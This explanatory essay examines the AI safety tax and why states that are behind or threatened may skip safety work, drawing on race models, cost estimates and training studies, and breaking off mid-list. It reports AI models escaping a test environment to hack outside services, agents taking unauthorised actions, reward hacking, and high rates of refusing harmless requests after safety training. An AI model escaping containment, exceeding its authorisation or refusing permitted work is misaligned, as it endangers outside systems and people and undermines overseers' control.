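# The safety tax, and why less capable states may be less willing to pay it when developing advanced AI

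## What the safety tax is and how the argument about weaker states runs

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to build a safe AI system instead of an otherwise equivalent unsafe one. A safe system here is one that does what its developers intend and that other people cannot easily use to cause serious harm. A company that pays the tax may lose customers to a competitor that does not, and a state may fall behind a rival in weapons, intelligence work or economic strength. The argument about weaker states is that those behind in AI, or facing a serious threat to their security, have stronger reasons than others not to pay the tax, and that their refusal gives rivals more reason not to pay it either.

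### One model, two releases

A company that has just trained a powerful model could sell it this week, with every ability open to every customer, or it could first spend several months testing it and building filters that block the most dangerous uses. The underlying model is the same either way. The safety tax is whatever the company loses by taking the slower route, whether revenue, market share or satisfied customers.

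Anthropic, an American AI company, came close to running both cases side by side in June 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, and a weaker model answers queries on certain topics, including cybersecurity. Anthropic tuned the filters to be strict, so they also catch some harmless requests, but they trigger on average in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without some of those safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

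The wide release also took time, coming months after Anthropic warned that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). About 150 organisations had been using an earlier preview since April, and Jacobs, in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, reported that testing and feedback from those months helped shape the restrictions.

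Even so, this case doesn't show precisely how large the tax was, because Anthropic never sold the less restricted version to everybody and nobody knows what it would have earned. The safety tax is generally hard to measure because it is the difference between something a developer did and something it did not do. A closer comparison came in September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are also the same model with different levels of safeguard (BGR, *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*). *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that in Anthropic's own table the public version scored 5.1 points below the other on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because tasks unrelated to hacking triggered its cyber safeguards.

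### Paying the tax and reducing it

The idea predates the term "safety tax". In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25 per cent chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. He argued that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this with analogies, such as space probes that nobody can correct after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times as much per line. His estimate was a reasoned guess, since nobody had built an advanced AI in either way.

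*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with making the term popular. Christiano laid out his framework in a 2019 talk, shared in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). According to a reader's summary beneath that post, his main slide divides the work of making AI go well into alignment (getting systems to try to do what people want), competence, and coping with the effects of AI. The tax appears only under alignment, as extra technical work, and one job of policy is to make developers better able to pay it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager take the term from Christiano in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and define it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one.

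Filters like the ones in Fable 5 guard against human misuse, which falls outside alignment in Christiano's sense. The difference matters little for the argument about states, because a government in a hurry can save time by skipping either alignment work or misuse prevention.

In *Alignment Tax*, markovial and Dakara describe Christiano's useful distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies and governments pay the tax when they hold a system back until it is aligned, whatever that takes. They can reduce it by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding easier ways to align existing ones. For example, a law that forbids release before a six-month test makes developers pay the tax, while a new test that gives the same assurance in two weeks reduces it.

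OpenAI has reduced the safety tax in practice. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike recalls that the alignment stage took his team there about nine months for GPT-3, an early large language model, but later only about three because the team could reuse data and code. He warns that such savings will run out, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

A weaker state that refuses to delay a project by six months may well accept a delay of two weeks. Research that reduces the safety tax can therefore change what such a state does, even if the state is no more willing to pay the tax than before.

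The size of the tax can in principle lie anywhere between two extremes. If safety costs nothing, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system. If making a system safe destroys all its performance, the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. markovial and Dakara expect something in between, and Jensen and colleagues give the in-between an exact form:

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

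Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, A is how productive safety spending is, and α is how well safety improves as that spending grows. θ is the size of the tax. If θ is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in performance lowers safety by about half a per cent, unless the developer spends more on safety to compensate. The tax can be close to zero or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the tax vary with the level of capability, which covers both a tax that persists and a safety problem that someone eventually solves.

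### What the tax consists of

Money is only part of the safety tax. Leike sorts the costs into development, time to deployment, and performance. Development covers researchers' hours, computing power, and the wages of people who rate a model's answers. Time to deployment is the delay between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release.

Lost performance is harder to quantify, and he suggests converting it into computing power. Suppose the safer model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one to match the unsafe model. It then needs twice the computing power, and the tax is 100 per cent. A state short of chips may not have the extra computing power to make up the lost performance.

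Safety restrictions rule out some uses altogether. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate work. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike treats this as a performance tax, though he concedes that other differences between the products might explain the result. He thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax could be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily.

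### Why delay costs more in a race

A race is a contest in which a state or company gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. The leader is ahead, the laggard is behind, and the lead is the distance between them in time or capability. These terms refer only to AI, so a state with a large nuclear arsenal is still a laggard if its AI is behind. Cutting corners means building or using a system before doing the safety work that its developer knows how to do or could soon learn to do.

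Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. If AI transforms the economy gradually over several decades, date is mostly irrelevant, and the systems with the best mix of performance and price prevail. He also imagines a world in which the first system past some threshold improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that world, a project that takes 100 days longer to build its system loses, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price.

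A developer with no rivals that waits 100 days gives up 100 days of income, but a developer racing to finish first can lose the whole prize by waiting that long. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a formal model to reach the related conclusion that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the probability of victory.

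The value of winning depends on enmity, meaning how bad a rival's victory is for a state. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) represent enmity as e, a number from 0 to 1. A team scores 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds first. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy technologies before learning how to minimise their risks. They use the same scale shifted down by one, giving 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. As an illustration, they think the United Kingdom is unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might.

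In these models, shared risk is the chance of a disaster that harms both the state that causes it and its rivals. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser that misreads intelligence data and recommends a preemptive strike, starting an unplanned war. Another example is the theft of AI cyberweapons, which would leave all states more vulnerable.

Some invented numbers show how delay and enmity combine. Suppose that waiting for safety work lowers a state's chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent, that hurrying brings a probability d of a shared disaster, and that the rival's own system is safe. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and a rival's win −e, where e is the state's enmity towards the rival, the state can expect −0.7e if it waits and −d − (1 − d) × 0.5e if it hurries. The two are equal when d = 0.2e / (1 − 0.5e). With the same technology and the same delay, the state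 therefore gains from hurrying if the risk of disaster is below about 2 per cent when enmity is 0.1, and below about 33 per cent when enmity is 0.9.

### The argument in five premises

The argument about weaker states can now run as follows.

1. Safety has a cost. The safe version takes more money, time, staff or computing power, or it does less.
2. The cost worsens the state's position relative to its rivals.
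3. A state that is behind, or under threat, values relative position more than a state that is ahead and secure.
4. Part of the harm from an accident falls on others.
5. The state can still change the outcome by hurrying.

Politicians already talk as if the claim about relative position were true. At the Paris AI summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this remark in its account of how governments treat regulation as in conflict with national security. Jensen and colleagues write that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals.

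The claim that weaker states value position more resembles an argument about companies. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes that each further gain in a developer's capability is worth less than the last. If so, a developer will give up more progress for safety as it becomes more powerful, because that progress matters less to it. By the same reasoning, a weaker developer will give up less.

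When some of the harm would fall on other countries, a government that counts only its own losses takes more risk than the world would choose. This applies to strong states as much as to weak ones, so it doesn't by itself explain why laggards would take more risk. The last premise, that hurrying must improve a state's chance of winning, further limits the argument to states that are behind but still able to catch up. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, while those a little closer know that they can still win, but only if they cut corners.

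If all five premises hold, a state that is behind or threatened will tend to skimp on safety where an otherwise similar state that is ahead and secure would pay the tax. It will also accept more shared risk than the other countries exposed to that risk would want. A government could fully understand the danger and still find that hurrying was its best choice. A leading state that sees a laggard hurrying may decide that waiting is too risky and hurry too.

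"How much safety costs an AI developer" covers whether the safety tax is large and whether it changes a state's position. The premise about valuing position combines several kinds of weakness, which "Four ways in which a state can be less capable" separates. "When falling behind makes a state cut corners" tests that premise for states that are behind, and also tests whether hurrying can still change the outcome. "Why a serious security threat can lead a state to skip safety" tests the premise for threatened states. "How one state's corner-cutting changes its rivals' choices" covers harm to others and the pressure that passes from one state to the next.

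## How much safety costs an AI developer

The argument about weaker states assumes that someone gains by skipping safety work. Published figures for the safety tax range from about a thousandth of a training budget to two-thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests. They vary this much mainly because some cover only the price of testing a model, while others measure how safety training affects its abilities.

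### The price of testing

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a very low estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), which looks at the most discussed American proposals of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under these proposals, the biggest AI companies would publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could attack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

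Alexander estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar ones. He guessed that these were $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent as an overall figure. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the rules that campaigners might seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

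He puts American computing power at ten times China's and takes this to be worth a lead of one to two years. Adding 2 per cent to American costs would cut the ratio to about 9.8. If each equal percentage increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, reached a similar share of training costs. She put the cost of a good set of pre-release tests at about $235,000, which is 0.12 per cent of the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini ($191 million) and 0.3 per cent of that for GPT-4 ($78 million). *AI safety and the US China arms race*, a longer paper from her employer, the Center for AI Policy, concludes that mandatory testing would probably cost less than 0.5 per cent of upfront training costs. Alexander allows about a hundred times as much for tests as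 Wilson, but his training bill is also more than a hundred times larger. A testing bill that is trivial for a company of that size would be a much greater burden for a small developer.

These estimates leave out the cost of responding when a model fails a test. Finding out that a model can help someone make a weapon may cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but the company then has to retrain the model, restrict it or hold it back. The safety tax includes those costs too, and testing is the smallest part of it.

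### Friction between safety work and development

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan (2025) accepted most of Alexander's points but disagreed with how he measured the cost. A budget line shows the full cost of safety work only if that work is separate from everything else a company does, and Krishnan thinks no organisation works that way. Engineers wait for approvals, attend reviews and change plans, so the company improves its models more slowly.

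His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in the legal department. He believes the strain on the business is far greater than that. He also worries that compliance work will put off talented young researchers, and that rules tend to grow once an agency exists to enforce them, as financial regulation did after 2008.

Alexander answered that his estimate already included friction. He had put the tests alone at a tenth of 1 per cent, then multiplied by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 per cent as an insider's view of the extra cost, but he thought of friction as a limit on how fast an organisation can move, which need not be proportional to what it spends.

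Alexander is right about the double counting, but he based his multiplier on informally asking a few people at AI companies. Krishnan offers no measurement either, and he concedes that Facebook's lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown. Their disagreement would matter for a race only if friction were many times larger than Alexander thinks. If it were 10 per cent of training costs, a possibility Alexander considers, the same conversion gives a loss of two weeks to a month. He compares this with American chip exports, which he fears could shrink a thirtyfold advantage in computing power to 1.7 times. By that conversion, selling the chips would set the United States back well over a year.

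### What safety training does to reasoning

Safety training can cost very little money and still greatly reduce a model's performance. In one experiment in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten minutes of safety training on eight Nvidia H200 chips halved a model's reasoning score.

Huang and colleagues tested s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, on competition mathematics (AIME24), other hard mathematics problems (MATH500) and advanced science questions (GPQA). They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies and tested it again. In one version of the training data, DirectRefusal, every reply was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, taken from a dataset called SafeChain, the replies contained long reasoning before the answer.

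DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent. It also cut average accuracy from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, below the 40.8 per cent that the underlying model scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8 per cent of the time. A related model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lost just 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training, mostly because the training made it only slightly safer, reducing its share of harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent.

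Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from the source of the training examples. Researchers usually take safe replies from a different model, so the training also pushes the model being trained away from its own way of reasoning. Xie and colleagues had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the replies in its own words before training on them. With the rewritten DirectRefusal replies, its average accuracy fell from 57.8 to 48.7 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent after training on the originals, and it remained almost as safe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports favourable trade-offs from a similar approach, in which models generate their own safety examples.

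Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure as well as the data. At each step, their method works out the direction of change that would most improve safety, s, and the direction that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety step that would undo reasoning:

adjusted safety step = s − [min(0, s·r) / |r|²] × r

Here s·r is negative when the two directions conflict. If it is zero or positive, the method leaves the safety step unchanged. The method prevents losses only to a first approximation, but the measured losses were small. Average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell by 0.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and rose by 0.5 for one twice that size. When Sun and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,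 fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent.

The table gives reasoning and safety scores out of 100, where higher is better. Each study used its own tests, so the levels are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Reasoning, before → after | Safety, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 → 32.5 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
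| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8 → 40.7 | 38.3 → 98.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 82.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |

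Part of the apparent fall in the safety tax, almost to zero in about a year, comes from the choice of model and tests. The STAR-1 rows show that training on this older safety dataset lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points and another's by only 4.

The SAVeR² model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. Sun and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original model wrongly refused 4.7 per cent of these. The version whose safety scores match those in the table refused 47.7 per cent, and extra training on harmless examples reduced this only to 22.3 per cent. A user with an innocent question about chemicals or computer security would notice the difference.

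*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that existing remedies reduced the loss but left a slight one. Anthropic's public Fable 5.1 also scored a few points below the less restricted Mythos 5.1 on command-line work. However, nearly all of these results concern only refusing harmful requests. They are of little use for estimating what developers would have to give up to make sure that a capable system does not pursue aims they never intended.

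### The pauses of summer 2026

That kind of failure delayed work at two leading companies in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause in August.

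Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as Critical. OpenAI had already slowed work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

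Anthropic also paused some work, after three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. It halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own tests, and suspended the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August most of that training had resumed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some environments would stay suspended until staff had reviewed them by hand or a new monitoring system was ready.

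Besides the delay, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy since early April. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* quotes the company as saying that this effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. This looks much like the friction Krishnan describes, and estimates based on the price of tests would not include it.

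Two weeks is at least twice the loss implied by Alexander's full 2 per cent. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI stopped only one stage of training on some of its models and probably lost less than two weeks of progress overall. But its largest run was delayed for longer.

Both companies were also repairing failures that had already happened. Roon, a popular AI commentator quoted by Fortune, wrote: "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." A company that had secured its test environments earlier might have faced a shorter delay, so part of the delay may come from having skipped safety work before.

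The pauses also bear on the argument's second premise, that paying the tax weakens a developer's position relative to its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down during the same summer, so neither can have lost much ground to the other. A competitor that kept training at full speed would have gained on both. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, months before it paused, according to Axios.

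### A model of safety and performance

The experiments and pauses show what safety cost particular developers. Jensen and colleagues ask how a developer would divide its resources if safety and performance drew on the same computing power. Their equation for safety includes performance, which has an equation of its own:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

B is how productive the developer is, and β is how well performance improves with more computing power. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance, so if two developers have performance of 60 and 40, the stronger wins 60 per cent of the time. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and in a disaster every developer bears a loss. Each developer also pays for the computing power it uses. Spending more on performance therefore improves a developer's chance of winning, but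 it may also make a disaster more likely, in which case no one gets the prize.

The size of the tax, θ, determines how much an increase in performance reduces safety. When θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and safety requires only the computing power that the developer devotes to it. A negative θ would mean that better systems are also safer, so a developer racing for performance would gain some safety without devoting any computing power to it.

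Suppose that in the model α, which is how well safety improves with spending, and β are both 0.5. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power of (0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by about 19 per cent. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by about 16 per cent, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it.

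A higher price makes developers buy less computing power, which reverses this process. Among identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in the example. When the tax is below that threshold, raising the price makes a disaster more likely, because developers lose safety work that would have outpaced performance.

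Jensen and colleagues found this pattern in their model by computing the outcome for many combinations of values, but did not prove it. The result also assumes that the developers are alike. If θ is low and only the more productive developer gets cheaper computing power, the gap between them widens, which can lead the other to cut corners on safety. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety.

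Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and the available clues conflict. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's average accuracy from 40.8 to 63.4 per cent, but also raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. Among three models built on the same base, those that gained more in reasoning also gave more harmful answers, as we would expect if θ were positive.

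*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compares 32 models and finds that the three safest were all reasoning models. It credits their ability to reason and reflect on their own answers. This more hopeful result might suggest that θ is low or negative. But the developers of those models may simply have put more work into safety, and a ranking of finished products cannot separate that effort from the effect of reasoning.

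### Why the tax may change as systems grow more capable

θ stays fixed in that model, while Cotton-Barratt asks how much safety investment a technology needs at each level of capability. For some problems the requirement levels off once somebody finds a solution. Engineers can use error-correcting codes on any noisy signal at little extra cost. Computer security is different, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in and the defenders have to keep up.

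He measures the tax as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment, so a project that needs $10 million of safety work for every $100 million spent on capability faces a tax of 10 per cent. He expects the tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. If the peak reached 40 per cent, a government that always insisted on 10 per cent would be safe before and after the peak, but not during it. The tax also depends on how much risk people accept. When they understand a problem poorly, as with AI, keeping the risk small may cost far more than keeping it moderate, so a state willing to gamble could save a great deal.

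A companion piece, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), suggests that the safety tax for AI is highest for systems somewhat more intelligent than people. Cotton-Barratt argues that systems at about the human level have few ways to cause a global catastrophe on their own, and that researchers will have had plenty of practice at aligning AI by the time much stronger systems exist. In between, AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. He says he is not very confident in these judgments, which are about systems that do not exist yet.

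Current evidence is mixed on whether the safety tax is falling. The alignment stage at OpenAI shrank from nine months to three after GPT-3, and newer training methods damage reasoning less than older ones did. But in its assessment of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic writes that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The improvements mostly concern teaching a model how to answer, while the growing difficulties concern controlling a model that acts by itself. If more capable systems act by themselves more often, the overall tax could rise even as its older parts shrink.

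### When safety pays for itself

Safety work imposes no tax on a developer if customers value its results enough to offset its cost. Krishnan points out that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, such as stopping a model from inventing facts or flattering its users, and that companies might simply call this work "product". A developer that skipped it would have a worse model to sell.

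Wilson similarly expects testing to increase trust in AI and its use across whole economies, as it does for aircraft and food. When she wrote in 2024, only 5 per cent of American businesses were using AI and only 39 per cent of Americans would trust it at work. These figures are evidence that trust was low, but not that mandatory tests would have increased it.

Alexander suggests that safety rules might even help the United States in its race with China. Securing a data centre against an AI trying to hack its way out also secures it against spies trying to hack in. Krishnan replies that AI companies already spend heavily on such security because their models are worth billions of dollars. If so, the rules add little to the security that companies would have anyway.

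Even where better systems are safer, a safety tax can remain in how people use them. Jensen and colleagues give the example of whether a car's self-driving mode works only on motorways or also on city streets. Research may improve safety and performance together, but the car still does more, at greater risk, if it is allowed to drive itself in the city. A government makes a similar choice when it decides whether an AI may only advise its officers or may also act without them.

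Alignment work can make an army's AI more useful by making it more reliable. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did, could start an attack that nobody ordered during a crisis. Commanders who feared this would keep the agent away from important work, and a rival with a slower but dependable system might get more use out of its AI.

Companies use filters against misuse to withhold help with hacking or explosives from the public. An army may want that help, but it need not accept those filters. Wilson notes that security agencies can arrange to use models before their public release, so tests required for that release would not delay the agencies.

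An army is most likely to skip the search for faults that rarely show up in trials. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed. If a drone misses its target in one trial out of ten, the army will notice and pay to fix the fault. It has much less reason to spend six months looking for a fault that might appear once in ten thousand uses, especially if most of the victims would live in other countries.

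## Four ways in which a state can be less capable

In arguments about AI safety, people may call a state "less capable" because it is behind in AI, militarily weaker than a rival, or short of the money, computing power, experts and competent institutions that AI work requires. Some also use the term for a state that faces an acute threat, such as an invasion, even if it is strong in every other way. These four conditions affect safety differently, and many states meet only one of them.

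### How the conditions come apart

The table gives rough judgements of how AI in six states compares with AI in the United States, which leads in frontier models (the most capable general AI systems at a given time).

| State | Behind in AI | Militarily weaker than its main rival | Short of resources for frontier AI | Under acute threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Slightly | Somewhat | Only advanced chips | No |
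| Russia | Far | Yes, but a nuclear equal | Yes | At war by its own choice |
| South Korea | Far | Only in nuclear weapons | Partly | Standing threat |
| Israel | Far in general models | No | Partly | Yes |
| Ukraine | Far in general models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uruguay | Far | No military rival | Yes | No |

China is close behind the leader. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, and British and American government testers measured how far it could get in taking over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. China also has a very large army and plenty of money and engineers.

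Russia matches the United States in nuclear weapons but is far behind it in AI. Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, note that Russia has gaps in computing power and algorithms but has still worked on AI guidance for a hypersonic missile.

South Korea is rich and technically advanced, but it can't compete on scale. One of its government-backed models, A.X K1, was trained on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the American think tank CNAS's index of state-backed projects. Woodward and Rogoyski put a typical frontier cluster in 2026 at 100,000 chips, about 65 times as many.

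Israel and Ukraine both face acute threats, but Israel has stronger armed forces than its neighbours, while Ukraine is fighting a much larger power. Ukraine also depends on foreign suppliers for much of its military technology. But a state can be ahead in some military uses of AI even if it is far behind in general models. In August 2026 the United Kingdom, which has a far bigger AI industry than Ukraine, became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data (*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, War on the Rocks, 2026).

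### What each condition predicts

A state that is behind in AI has a reason to rush the development of new models, but only if it could still catch up, which is much more true of China than of Uruguay. A militarily weak state has a reason to rush drones, cyberweapons and anything else that might offset a rival's strength. It could do very little testing of its drones while still testing its civilian chatbots carefully.

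A shortage of resources can lead to poor safety work even when a state has no close rival. It can also keep a state out of the race. A state under acute threat has reason to use whatever system is ready now, since a safer one that arrives after a defeat is of no use. If a state is careless because of the threat, its standards should recover when the threat passes, whereas a shortage of experts would remain.

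Several of these conditions often occur together, so a single case rarely shows which one matters. If Ukraine fielded a drone without adequate tests, all four could be responsible. Comparing Ukraine with Israel would be more useful, because both are under threat but only Ukraine is militarily weaker than its main enemy.

Europe's position shows that being behind or threatened does not always make a government less cautious. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes a growing divide within the alliance. The United States, driven by competition with China, increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints on military AI. Its European allies are behind it in AI and geographically much closer to Russia, but they focus on making military AI safe, transparent and accountable.

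This is evidence about official policy, and armies may behave less carefully than their governments' strategies suggest. Most European states are also not trying to beat the United States to the frontier and have long relied on American protection, which may explain their caution. The ICDS researchers want European armies to adopt AI faster, but also safely.

### Unwilling, unable or owing less

An unwilling state could do the safety work but decides against it because the work would delay its systems or reduce their performance too much. An unable state lacks the money, people or institutions to do the work. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both deploy systems after few tests.

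A state may be unable to pay the safety tax simply because some safety costs do not shrink with the project. If a thorough testing programme cost a hypothetical $50 million whatever the size of the model, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $5 billion project and 25 per cent to that of a $200 million one. Two governments that care equally about safety could therefore make different choices, because the poorer one might have to drop a large part of its project to pay for the testing.

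In practice, testing can cost even more relative to development. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can adapt an existing model to its own language for less than $10 million, but that independent testing and training people to run the systems cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A state with one such model could therefore spend several times as much on testing and training as on adapting the model. The burden is smaller if the same testers check many models, or if several states share the testers. If five states with $200 million projects split the $50 million programme equally, each would pay 5 per cent of its project's cost, provided that their systems were similar enough for the same tests.

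Lack of money is a much smaller problem for the basic pre-release tests that Wilson priced at a fraction of 1 per cent of training costs. A government that skips these tests can hardly blame their cost, though it may lack people who know how to run them.

Money also doesn't help much if nobody has the authority to act on a bad test result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the European Union, none of which it counts as hosting a frontier developer. Almost every testing body it identified lacked the power to act on its findings, and only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required model developers to test their models. Governments might lack the will to close these gaps, but they might also find it hard to regulate foreign companies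 that they can neither license nor tax.

A state that cannot test an AI system can usually still choose not to use it. For example, it can keep engineers in charge of its power grid instead of handing control to an untested system. If it uses the system anyway, its inability to test does not by itself explain that decision.

Spending little on safety can also be reasonable, because a weaker system may need fewer safeguards. Some laws already require less of developers of weaker systems. California's SB 53 treats a model as frontier only if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it. Schwab and colleagues note that, by published estimates, the models of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below that threshold. The EU likewise places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk.

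Many national models are far smaller than frontier models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of state-backed models built from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the values learned in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, at least 40 times as many. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one such state-backed model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents. The canton needs accurate translations and good data security, but it would gain little from months of testing whether the model can help build a biological weapon.

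However, the size of a model is only a rough guide to its danger. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so in two years a developer could match today's models with an eighth as much. A fixed computing threshold would then miss models as capable as those it covers now. The danger also depends on how a model is used. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, and the software in a drone can be far weaker than any frontier model. A state owes less only if its system would do little harm where people use it.

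Three questions, asked in order, can tell the cases apart.

1. Would the missing safety work substantially reduce the risk from this system in its intended use? If not, the state owes less, and its low spending is no evidence of carelessness.
2. If the work would help, would the state do it once somebody supplied the money, experts and authority, even though the delay and any loss of performance remained? If so, the state was unable.
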